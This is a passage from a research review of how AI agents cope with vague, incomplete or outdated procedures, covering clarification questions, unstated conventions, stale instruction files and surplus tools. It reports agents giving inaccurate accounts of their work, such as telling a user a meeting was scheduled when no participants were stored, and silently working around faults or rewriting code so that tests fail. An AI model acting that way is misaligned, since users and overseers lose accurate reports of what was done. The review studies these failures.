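Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, compared agents with and without someone to ask. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, removing much of the detail. Each agent tried to fix the bug with the full report, with the short report alone, and with the short report plus a simulated user. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the full report and a list of the files to change, and answered that it didn't know when asked about anything they didn't cover.

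In this first experiment, the instructions required the agents to ask. Answers raised the number of faults fixed by up to 74% compared with the short report alone, the equivalent of fixing 174 faults instead of 100. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report, DeepSeek-v2 reached 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

The Claude Sonnet models usually searched the code first, then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions and Qwen 3 Coder 6.0, but by one measure the answers they received contained almost the same amount of new information. Qwen 3 Coder often asked which files to change, then searched the code for them even after being told. DeepSeek-v2 asked about details of the program that the person reporting a fault would be unlikely to know.

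The shortened reports probably exaggerate the benefit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that vague reports by real users contain more error messages and code snippets than GPT-4o's versions, which gives an agent more information. Their simulated user was also more cooperative than many real users. But Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details from its training, which made the short reports look less harmful than they would be for a company's private code.

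### Knowing when to ask

A second experiment tested whether agents could tell the full reports from the short ones. Each agent received one or the other and could ask questions. The neutral instructions said it could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate ones told it to check carefully that it had everything it needed, and the strong ones called questions critical to success. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of full reports on which the agent asked a needless question, and the second is the share of short reports on which it failed to ask.

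| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |

Encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, and made DeepSeek-v2 ask less. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved in both respects. A prompt that works for one model may therefore fail when that model is replaced. Vijayvargiya and colleagues looked for questions only in the first three turns, so they may have missed some agents that searched first and asked later.

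*Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied shorter tasks that need only a few tool calls. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 instructions for 100 tools. Of the faulty instructions, 56% lacked necessary information, 17% contained an error, 15% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11% could refer to more than one thing. These percentages are consistent with 150 faulty instructions, or 15% of the total.

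The researchers then altered 200 clear instructions to give them the same kinds of fault, and tested a prompt that tells the model to check for missing or wrong details before each tool call and ask about them. When information was missing, adding this to a standard step-by-step prompt raised the share of tasks in which GPT-4o asked the right question from 52% to 90%, but the share with a correct final result rose only from 34% to 36%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the right question in only 54% of tasks, yet its correct results rose from 20% to 50%. Asking the right question and using the answer correctly seem to be separate abilities. GPT-4o succeeded only 54% of the time even on clear instructions, so many of its failures had other causes.

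Suri and colleagues calculate when an agent should ask instead of leaving the decision to the model. Their program, SAGE-Agent, has a model propose possible tool calls and mark each unknown parameter. If an unknown parameter has four possible values, each gets a probability of 1/4. The program estimates how much an answer would raise the probability of the best call, then subtracts a penalty for asking about the same parameter again. If the remainder is large enough, it asks the user. The calculation considers only whether a call is right and ignores how much harm a wrong call would do, so it treats deleting the wrong file the same as playing the wrong song.

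Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent with a simulated user on ClarifyBench, a set of 716 tasks such as editing documents and booking travel. The July 2026 version of their paper reports "7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks", where coverage is the share of tool calls with the correct parameters. These are relative gains. With GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent's coverage was 59.7%, compared with 42.9–55.7% for the other methods, a gain of 4 to 17 percentage points. It asked 1.4 questions per ambiguous task, fewer than any other method. It also asked 1.1 questions per task when the request was already complete and it ideally would have asked none.

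More reasoning doesn't appear to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was above low, and that the extra effort barely improved its answers. They suggest that models use the additional reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether they have understood the request.

### Should agents ask more?

One reason to have agents ask more questions is that they seldom ask on their own. In *Ambig-SWE*, models almost never asked unless the instructions mentioned asking, and in UnderSpecBench they often acted on a target they had no way to identify. Answers help a great deal when agents get them, as LHAW also found. Answering a question usually takes somebody a minute or two, whereas restoring a deleted database can take days, if it is possible at all.

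A good question can also be short. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asked for code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and their ID numbers before asking about the order. CodeLlama-70B sorted by ID in ascending order without asking.

The main argument against asking is that gaps may be rare in everyday work. Half of the requests in the *Ambig-SWE* test were incomplete, but suppose that only 50 out of 1,000 were. With strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would ask about 45 of the 50 incomplete requests, but also about 342 of the 950 complete ones, so only 12% of its questions would be useful. Claude Sonnet 4 would ask about 41 incomplete requests and 29 complete ones, so 59% of its questions would be useful. People who receive mostly pointless questions may stop reading them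 carefully. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests for permission, although this could also mean that most of the proposed actions were fine.

An answer may also be unavailable or wrong. The supervisor might be asleep, or might never have known why the procedure requires a second check. All four question-asking studies, from the teams of Nguyen-Hien, Vijayvargiya, Wang and Suri, relied for their main results on simulated users, who have the right answer available and never get annoyed.

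Most of this disagreement would disappear if agents could ask only when it mattered, and several recent systems try to do this by making the search for gaps a separate job. *CONTRA* (2026) collects many possible questions about a coding task, then filters out the unnecessary ones. It found more of the necessary questions than the Claude Code and OpenHands harnesses did with the same model. *Ask or Assume* (2026) reports that a team of agents did better on incomplete coding tasks than a single agent, which succeeded in 61.2% of them, and that the team saved its questions for the harder tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler method. The model rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold.

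All of these methods depend on the request looking incomplete. A procedure that omits the rule about the supervisor's permission looks finished, so an agent has no reason to rate its uncertainty as high. AM-Bench's agents also rarely asked when a constraint was missing. Encouraging agents to ask more would probably add questions about delivery charges and still let the $400 payment through. The organisation has to decide in advance which actions of this kind need approval and build the check into the tool. A payment tool that rejects refunds above $100 without the supervisor's approval works whether or not the agent notices a gap, and it interrupts her only for the larger refunds.

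## Whether models can supply knowledge the author left unstated

An agent can fill a gap in its instructions without detecting it or asking about it if it has already learned what belongs there. For example, a model told to email a customer will include a greeting even if no step mentions one. Whether it can fill in a missing rule the same way depends on where it could have learned the rule.

### General know-how and local convention

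A model can learn general know-how in training, such as that paint needs to dry before a second coat. It can't learn a local convention such as the refund shop's code R2 this way unless the organisation has published it. The agent has to get an unpublished convention from its instructions, the organisation's records or a person.

Whether people can put knowledge into words is a separate question from whether models have it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) summarises the sociologist Harry Collins's view that tacit knowledge comes either from bodily experience or from life in a social group. It adds that models have clearly acquired some tacit knowledge, because understanding ordinary language depends on it. But models could learn English from the writing of hundreds of millions of people, and the staff of one returns desk may never have written down what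 R2 means.

No amount of ability can make up for a convention that leaves no trace in anything the agent can see. Suppose 100 shops have a procedure that allows refunds "within 30 days". Staff count from delivery in 70 of the shops and from the date of the order in the other 30. If everything else the agent sees is the same, it can't tell which kind of shop it is working for. If it counts from delivery with probability q, the share of shops where it applies the right rule is, on average:

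0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The highest possible value is 70%, when q = 1. A better model may know that counting from delivery is more common, and so reach 70% where a weaker one gets 50%. Even the better model needs evidence about the particular shop to exceed 70%.

### StepBench: everyday procedures with something missing

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested general know-how with 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The procedures cover 81 categories, from garden pests to computers, and half have four steps or fewer. The researchers turned each procedure into five tasks and tested 12 models, two of them in two settings.

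| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 78.8% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 78.2% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Spot a wrong step, taken from another procedure in the same category | 71.1% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 63.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Write the next step | 79.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Seven of the 14 configurations, all open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, found the missing step between 23% and 31% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best models did far better, which supports the view that stronger models will fill more gaps of this kind. Some of the remaining errors may come from the test, since a majority of human annotators judged only 81.5% of the sampled reference procedures correct.

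An office agent has a harder job, because nobody shows it where the gap is or gives it four options to choose from. Rahmani and colleagues also had the models write whole procedures from the title alone, which is closer to what an agent does with a document that gives very little detail. A judge model found no critical failure in 92.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's procedures, compared with 53.6% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's procedure for making cake flour from ordinary flour included sifting the flour several times but left out the necessary cornstarch. Nobody carried out the procedures, and the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of a sample.

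### When a different order is also right

GPT-5.6 Sol restored the original order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Its answers for long procedures were still fairly close to the original. On a measure that gives partial credit for order, its score fell only from 86.8 to 76.6.

The percentages count every departure from the article's order as an error, even if the new order works just as well. In the refund procedure, an agent can check the returns log before the order system and reach the same decision, but it breaks a rule if it pays $400 before getting the supervisor's permission. Exact matching scores both orders zero. Longer procedures allow more harmless swaps as well as more real mistakes, so more than 33.1% of the model's orders for long procedures may have been workable, though the results don't show how many more.

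### Articles the models can't have read

The models may have read the wikiHow articles in training, so Rahmani and colleagues built a second set of 214 procedures from articles created in 2026, after the release of 11 of the 12 models. They couldn't confirm the relevant dates for GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared the two sets, adjusting for category and length.

Average scores fell by at most 1.4 percentage points for choosing a last step, choosing a missing step and spotting a wrong one. They fell by 8.3 points for reordering steps, 7.5 for writing the next step and 16.2 for writing whole procedures. Gemini 3 Flash lost about 20 points on reordering. In their abstract, Rahmani and colleagues take the stable scores as a sign that memorisation had little influence. But memory of an article should help most when a model has to reproduce its steps or their order, and scores fell most on those tasks.

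The newer articles also have shorter titles, which give a model less to work from. Matching the sets by title length instead of procedure length didn't reduce the drop in scores for whole procedures, although few of the older titles were short enough to compare. In their appendix, Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the comparison neither establishes memorisation nor rules it out. Either way, an organisation's private procedure will be new to the model, so the lower scores on the newer articles are probably the better guide to how it will perform.

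### Unwritten rules in a software project

Software projects are a good place to test knowledge of local conventions because a program can check the result. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write functions for existing projects, with access to all of each project's files. DeepSeek V3.2 in the OpenHands harness succeeded in 19.1% of tasks. Giving it all the code that each function depended on raised the success rate to about 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of that code raised it by only about one more percentage point.

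In one task, an agent had to set up a document-search system. The project puts every user's query into a fixed template before converting it into numbers, and the new function had to do the same with the stored documents so that the two would match. The function also had to add its language model to a shared register, where other parts of the program look for it. No file states either rule. The agent's function ran without an error message but failed every test, and the agent had never looked for the rules.

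Jiang and colleagues' system finds such rules by having the agent practice on existing code. It removes the body of a function, has the agent rewrite it, and compares the results of the two versions on the same inputs. The agent records the rules that explain the differences, and the harness shows it those rules when it later opens related code. The table gives success rates in OpenHands with and without these rules.

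| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest score without the rules and the highest with them. Its ability was of little use without the project's conventions. But Qwen3.6-Plus solved only two more of the 131 tasks with the rules, so missing conventions can't have been the main obstacle for every model.

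Jiang and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that an agent cannot recover this knowledge by analysing the source code directly. When they had DeepSeek V3.2 extract rules from the code without the practice stage, it succeeded in 27.5% of tasks, achieving about two-thirds of the full gain. The model could read the code that puts queries into the template, even though nobody had written down that documents need the same treatment.

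An office could try something similar by having an agent decide old refund requests and comparing its decisions with the staff's. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can uncover tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and help pass it on to novices. Past decisions also include the staff's mistakes, so someone who knows the work would have to check any rules the agent finds.

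### When the evidence is somewhere in the records

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find facts that a company's records imply but that no question or document states. They work at Eon, which developed the benchmark they used. The benchmark simulates a company's sales, support and other systems. It has eight questions that depend on such unstated facts, and the agents attempted each one three times. The table compares the results with those on 27 questions whose rules are all written down. The agents could run code in both tests.

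| Model | Correct with rules stated (of 27) | Correct with a fact hidden (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 |

One question is what discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record shows 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for each month of the contract in which the customer reported an urgent problem, up to 15. The customer reported urgent problems in four different months, which would make 20 points, so the cap applies and the company owes 15%.

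Stronger models close part of this gap. Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 did equally well when the rules were stated, but Fable 5.1 found far more of the hidden facts. It did even better in a harness that couldn't run code, getting 18 of 24 correct. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also worked out the unstated method behind an old sales report and applied it to current data in every attempt. This is encouraging for organisations with good records of past work.

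All the models did badly when they had to pick the right record from several similar ones, such as when they had to find which renewal offer a customer had signed. On the two hardest questions, the agents were right in 1 of 72 attempts. (The abstract says 84 attempts, but 12 agents making three attempts at each of two questions is 72.) Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made fewer tool calls on these two questions than on the other six, and always gave an answer. Presumably they stopped searching once they found a plausible record.

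The results come from one invented company, and the wording of the questions sometimes hints at a problem. In a question about a customer's credit, for example, the phrase "actually owed" suggests that the obvious record is wrong. An ordinary procedure would rarely contain such a hint.

### What users leave unsaid

Other unstated requirements apply only to one occasion, so neither training nor records can supply them. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates these from a user's habits. In its 130 tasks, a phone agent acts for an invented user with a history of 3,051 past events. If the user asks for a table at the usual restaurant tomorrow, the history shows which restaurant. Only the user knows the time and the number of guests, and the agent can ask a simulated version of the user.

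Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in 47.7% of tasks. It met 76.3% of the requirements that it could infer from the history and 51.3% of those it needed to ask about. In one task, an agent booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in, without treating them as something to decide. Ning and colleagues chose answers that differed from the app's default settings where they could, so accepting the defaults fails more often in the test than it might on a real phone.

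More history helped Qwen 3.8-27B only with requirements it could infer from past habits. Fifty relevant events raised its score on these from 35% to 63%, and the full history added nothing further. Its score on the requirements it needed to ask about hardly changed, and the share it did ask about fell from 33.6% to 21.2% with the full history. The model often considered asking, then reasoned its way to a guess or read too much into past behaviour. A long record of past cases could therefore make an office agent more confident about a case that differs from them.

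Making Claude Sonnet 5 look for gaps and ask about them before starting work raised its success rate from 39.2% to 53.8%. It asked about 85.0% of the details that only the user knew, up from 25.7%, but the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%.

*π-Bench* (2026) also suggests that agents learn a person's preferences through exposure. It follows five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, through 20 work sessions each. The best model met or asked about 67.0% of the users' unstated requirements before the users had to mention them. When the researchers removed related earlier sessions, the share fell by an average of 9.5 points across three models.

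Newer models are not always better at supplying unstated knowledge. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test of unstated constraints, where agents couldn't ask questions, GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one model in a group of leading models had passed and at least one had failed. The models they name in that group include GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.1, so the selection may have distorted the comparison.

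### Storing what the procedure omits

If a model can't know a convention, someone has to supply it, and may have to supply it again whenever the standard operating procedure (SOP) changes. Suppose a developer corrects an agent's instructions to settle whether a $250 limit includes $250. If the company then raises the limit to $300 and generates new instructions from the SOP, the correction disappears. Nakayama and colleagues, at IBM Japan, try to prevent this by storing "contextual knowledge" separately from the SOP.

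Their system compares the agent's instructions before and after the developer's edits, extracts what the developer added, and sorts it into four categories.

| Category | Example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Process clarification | Whether a limit includes the exact amount | SOP |
| Edge case | Ask the director if the manager is unavailable | SOP |
| Domain-specific rule | Approval has four levels | SOP |
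| Implementation detail | Which system address receives the request | Contextual knowledge file |

Most local conventions therefore go back into the SOP once a person approves them, and the separate file is left with mainly technical details.

To test whether anything gets lost, Nakayama and colleagues generated a new "skill", a package of instructions and code for an agent, from the revised SOP and the stored knowledge. A language model, Claude Opus, then compared it with the version the developer had corrected by hand and judged whether the two were functionally equivalent, meaning they would do the same job. The paper doesn't report running the skills on any requests.

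Nakayama and colleagues report in their abstract that the approach raised functional equivalence from 12% to 58%. According to their discussion of limitations, these figures reflect two ways of judging, not an improvement in the skills. Equivalence was 12% when the judge had a plain prompt, 29% when it also had the stored knowledge, and 58% when it had a further report that classified points partly by how consistently they appeared across the model's runs. Giving the judge the stored knowledge is defensible because it can show that an apparent difference is harmless. But half of the 58% depends on the extra report, and the researchers acknowledge that its labels may have inflated the result.

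The 12% and 58% come from 24 trials, three for each of eight workflows. The methods and results sections describe only three workflows (expense approval, hiring and copy editing). For these three, people assisted by a language model judged 8 of 9 trials (89%) equivalent. The 89% is not comparable with the 58% because both the workflows and the judging differed.

The abstract also reports that knowledge stored earlier covered 79.5% of the new gaps created when the researchers revised the SOPs in three ways. The results section doesn't explain the revisions or how the researchers counted coverage, so the figure is only a rough indication. Even if it is right, somebody would still have to fill about one in five of the new gaps.

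None of the three workflows described in detail came from a real office. A model wrote the expense procedure, and the other two were adapted from examples on Indeed, a job website. The stored timetable for chasing expense approvals on days 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 therefore doesn't record a real company's convention. The study tests whether a developer's decisions survive when the system regenerates a skill, but leaves open whether the system could discover what real employees know. Nakayama and colleagues also have no method yet for detecting when stored knowledge contradicts a revised SOP, so an old convention could stay in the file after the company has abandoned it.

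## Repeated steps, irrelevant detail and outdated guidance

An agent can also go wrong because its instructions contain too much or include outdated information. Four such problems could affect the refund procedure.

| Problem | Example | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated step | A second "look up the order number in the returns log", with no reason given | Skips a check that matters |
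| Background detail | A paragraph on how staff handled returns before the shop had a log | Follows the old method |
| Overlapping tools | Three tools that search the log by order, customer or parcel | Picks the wrong one, or wastes calls on all three |
| Outdated guidance | "Check the returns log", although the shop now records returns in the order system | Finds nothing in the old log and refuses a valid refund |

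Researchers have tested outdated guidance the most thoroughly and duplicated steps hardly at all.

### Background detail

In an early study of irrelevant text, Shi and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to school math word problems and found that models of the time, now long out of date, often got the answer wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) adapted the method to step-by-step instructions by adding a random sentence to each step, as in "Open jqC-3 and retrieve bsS-2. It is a nice day!" With two worked examples in the prompt, the score for steps fell from 22% to 18% when the instructions used ordinary words, but rose from 19% to 34% when they used invented ones. The score for the resulting states changed by only one percentage point in either case. Random sentences like these seem to do little consistent harm.

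Irrelevant text that looks like an instruction is riskier. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as translating a document or extracting information from it. Each document contained three leftover notes like those found in real files, such as "(revise this paragraph)" or "Output as JSON". A model passed only if it did the task, kept the right format and ignored all three notes. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model passed 66% of the tests and the largest passed 38%. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models read more structure into a document and so find more apparent instructions. Reasoning lowered the scores of the small and medium-sized Qwen3 models that use their whole network for every token, but raised the scores of the three that use only part of it. Leading proprietary models generally did better, but none was fully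 reliable.

In that test, everything in the document was material to work on, so ignoring the notes was always right. An agent is supposed to act on a procedure, though, and a leftover "(check with Dana first)" looks just like a step and may be one.

For the first version of SOP-Bench, Nandi and colleagues produced clear procedures, then had a model or a person rewrite some of them to add background, loosely related best practices and outdated alternatives. Running the same agent on those procedures before and after the rewrite would have isolated the effect of the added text, but they published scores only for the finished procedures. The 2026 version of SOP-Bench doesn't measure this effect separately either.

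Surplus text was probably not the main obstacle in SOP-Maze's bulk-order scenario. Once Wang and colleagues had narrowed the question to one rule, removing the other rules from the procedure made little further difference.

### Overlapping tools

Nandi and colleagues directly tested the effect of surplus tools. Their video annotation procedure, which prepares footage for training self-driving cars, needs six tools. They added 20 others, some of which do similar jobs, such as detecting objects, by different methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the ReAct design, succeeded in 37% of tasks with the six necessary tools and 20.8% with all 26.

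If both runs covered all 168 tasks, the agent got about 27 fewer correct results with the extra tools, which is too many to attribute to chance. But the test used one model and one procedure, and it doesn't show why the extra tools did harm. The 20 tools might confuse the agent because they resemble the right ones, or their descriptions might do harm just by making the prompt longer. Removing them also reveals which tools the task requires. Comparing 20 similar tools with 20 unrelated ones would help separate these explanations.

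The surplus tools also explain only part of the difficulty. Sonnet 4.5 still failed 63% of the tasks without them, while GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek R1 each succeeded on 58% of tasks with all 26 tools available.

Calling unnecessary tools doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In the first version of SOP-Bench, the video classification procedure had 25 tools, but each task needed only five. The function-calling agent called at least one unnecessary tool in every run, and about three-quarters of its tool calls failed, yet it got 52% of the cases right. In a company, though, an unnecessary call could have side effects that a call to a mock tool doesn't, such as sending a customer two emails.

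### Guides that don't match the environment

Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, built a benchmark called MIRAGE to test agents that have a clear goal but a faulty guide to reaching it. Three of its settings are simulated:

- **Navigation:** the agent crosses a village map of 12 by 12 squares to reach a destination, seeing only the squares around it.
- **Cooking:** it collects ingredients from places such as a farm and a shop, then prepares a dish.
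- **Game:** it explores a dungeon, makes a weapon and fights a final enemy.

The fourth setting has 450 tasks on realistic websites. The researchers removed steps from correct guides, inserted false details or made the wording vague. In other tests they left the guide unchanged and changed the environment, for example by blocking a road or renaming an item. Every task remained solvable.

They tested five models in the simulated settings, with 100 tasks per condition. The table shows the success rates of GPT-4.1-mini, with people's in brackets. A dash marks an untested combination.

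| Guide | Navigation | Cooking | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% (96%) | 98% (89%) | 70% (61%) |
| Information missing | – | 96% (78%) | 48% (67%) |
| Vague | – | 94% (100%) | 52% (83%) |
| False details | 72% (72%) | – | 12% (44%) |
| Environment changed | 65% (78%) | 91% (100%) | 42% (78%) |
| No guide | 30% (44%) | – | 16% (33%) |

In the game, false details hurt the agent most, leaving it slightly worse off than with no guide. Weaker models also had trouble when the environment changed. Qwen-3 14B succeeded in 88% of cooking tasks both with a correct guide and with one that was missing information, but in only 46% after the environment changed. It could often fill gaps from general knowledge, but after a change it first had to stop relying on the guide.

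Fu and colleagues conclude that people cope well with faulty guides and may even benefit from paying closer attention. But only five people took part, and they did only some of the tasks, so their higher scores with some faulty guides may be due to chance.

On the websites, the researchers tested GPT-4o, which succeeded on forum tasks 87% of the time with correct guides, 35–56% with faulty ones and 11% with none. It did better with faulty guides than with none on all four sites, which fits poorly with the researchers' remark that degraded guidance often does more harm than good. They did find, however, that a guide with half its steps missing was sometimes worse than none. An organisation would usually get better results by giving the agent an imperfect procedure than by giving it none.

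### Do agents notice the fault?

In MIRAGE, agents often failed to notice when the navigation guide was wrong. This failure accounted for 77% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors in those cases. One guide, written in summer, told the agent to turn left at a group of green firs and some red bushes. In winter, the agent reached the right spot but saw firs and bushes covered in snow, so it walked on to look for the green and red ones.

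Agents sometimes saw a solution but rejected it because it differed from the guide. In a cooking task, the guide told the agent to get corn from the farm, but the corn there wasn't ripe. The agent then saw corn in the shop, refused to buy it because the guide named the farm, and started cooking without it.

Warning the agent about the likely fault had mixed results. When ingredients had gone missing from storage, a warning and an example of how to recover raised success from 48% to 60%. When a navigation guide gave the wrong number of squares, warning the agent lowered success from 22% to 16%. Warnings also lowered success with a correct cooking guide, from 65% to 58%, because the agent began to doubt accurate instructions. A general notice that "this procedure may be out of date" could therefore do harm if most of the procedure is current.

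### Outdated files in software projects

The models in MIRAGE are old, but newer ones still follow outdated instructions. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated lines from the instruction files of real software projects. One gave a test command that pointed to a folder the developers had moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed, and nothing else changed, for a total of 732 runs.

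| Outdated line | Runs that used the old location | Bugs fixed with the outdated line | Runs that used the old location after removal of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

No task required the file in the third case, so the outdated line about it had no effect. The outdated test command did have an effect, because every bug fix ends with a test. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents had added a second command to shorten the output, and when that command succeeded, it hid the first one's failure. In 19 of the 40 Sonnet runs with the outdated test command, the first check of the repair tested nothing. Sonnet usually detected this and tried again, which took about two extra tool calls per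 run.

Deleting the outdated procedure worked less well than correcting it. Agents still guessed the old folder in 20 runs after the deletion, but none used it when the file named the new folder.

The agents ran into an outdated location in 133 runs and worked around it in 130, but told the user about the mismatch in only 21. None corrected the file or suggested doing so. They had been asked to fix a bug, so they didn't have to edit the file, but the next agent would run into the same problem.

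Unlike a wrong folder, an outdated convention may not produce an error. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 projects whose instruction files conflicted with the existing code, for example on how a program should report its progress. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

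Adding a one-sentence rule that existing code takes precedence over documentation reversed the result, and agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices. Xu and Wu recommend adding the rule everywhere, but in all their projects the file was the outdated source. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't updated its code yet, an agent following the rule would ignore the new convention. The agents' original choice was also defensible, since a new employee might well assume that the written standard is right and the code is behind. The more reliable benefit comes from the rule's instruction to report each conflict, which both agents did in all 160 runs. Someone who knows which source is current can then correct the other.

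### Does repeating a step cause errors?

No published experiment appears to duplicate one step and keep everything else the same. The claim that redundant steps confuse agents therefore rests on examples, such as the Texas clinic's two insurance checks, and on related tests.

Those tests suggest opposite mistakes. An agent might skip the second step because it already has a result. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with services such as a calendar. Before making a change, agents new to a service consulted its documentation in 70% of runs when a number had changed its meaning, and in every run when only the documentation listed the fields. After completing one similar task, they did so in at most 6% of runs. An agent that has read the returns log once may likewise not open it again, though the experiment didn't test that.

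Agents also repeat actions without being told to. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 34.2% of actions were redundant even when agents had human-written plans. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) attributes repeated tool calls in coding agents mainly to a lack of evidence about whether the first call was enough. An agent that checks the log twice may therefore be following the duplicated step, or it may have repeated the check anyway.

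Researchers could test this directly by borrowing the design of Mehtiyev and colleagues. The same agent would handle the same refunds under three versions of the procedure, with one lookup, two lookups, or two lookups and a reason for the second. In half of the cases, the log would change between the lookups. Researchers could then see how often the agent repeats the lookup without being told to, and when skipping the second lookup causes harm.

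### Repetition on purpose

Some repeated steps are deliberate, as the clinic's second insurance check seems to have been, so removing every repetition would be a mistake. Experiments support second checks. In one test by Xu and colleagues, the calendar service renamed its participants field from "attendees" to "guests". Agents that had used the old name often used it again, even though the tool's description listed the new one. The service accepted the request and stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the meeting. Reading the stored event afterwards exposed such errors and raised the success rate, but took more than twice as many model calls. Agents whose history included one such check tended to copy it along with the rest of the method.

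Repetition can also serve as emphasis. AM-Bench's meeting task includes two warnings, and nobody tested whether one would have been enough. Xu and colleagues found that an instruction to read the documentation helped only when it was next to the user's request and the documentation contained the answer. Repeating a rule at the step where it applies may therefore work better than stating it once at the top of a long procedure.

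## Rewriting procedures so that less has to be inferred

If someone who knows the work fills a gap in a procedure, every later run benefits. Schabert and Peters tested how much this helps by rewriting SOP-Bench's procedures and comparing an agent's results on the old and new wording. They hypothesize that a lack of "instructional specificity" limits agents more than the procedures' complexity does.

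### What makes a step specific

Schabert and Peters based the new wording partly on keywords from internet standards. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement and MAY as a true option. SHOULD means that a reader may have valid reasons to do something else, but has to weigh the consequences first.

These keywords can settle some ambiguities. If the Texas clinic's policy adopted Bradner's definition of SHOULD, a booking made two days ahead would be a valid reason to check the patient's insurance later than the usual 3 to 7 days before the appointment.

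Adding a keyword such as "MUST" doesn't supply a missing method or threshold, so "You MUST verify the return" is as vague as "verify the return". Schabert and Peters report that adding keywords alone made a negligible difference in early experiments, though they give no figures. The rewriting that worked also added the exact tool and parameters for each step, the thresholds for decisions, and instructions for unusual cases.

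Their example comes from the dangerous-goods procedure, in which an agent scores a product's safety data sheet, the document that lists its hazards. Proceda's *dangerous-goods*, a separate adaptation of the same procedure, has a fuller version of the step.

| Version | The step |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Calculate the safety data sheet score" |
| Rewritten by Schabert and Peters | "You MUST call calculate_sds_label_score..." |
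| Proceda | Take the hazard statements from Section 2 of the sheet, call the same tool with the product ID and the label text, and check that the score is between 1 and 5 |

Even a detailed version can leave gaps elsewhere. In Proceda's adaptation, the agent adds four scores to get a total from 4 to 20. If one score is missing, the agent replaces it with the highest of the others, and if more than two are missing, it gives up. The procedure has no rule for exactly two missing scores. The agent then assigns a class from A to D, with higher totals in more severe classes, but the procedure has no cut-offs between them. A product with a total of 11 could be in B or C. The agent can't divide the range into four equal bands either, because there are 17 possible totals.

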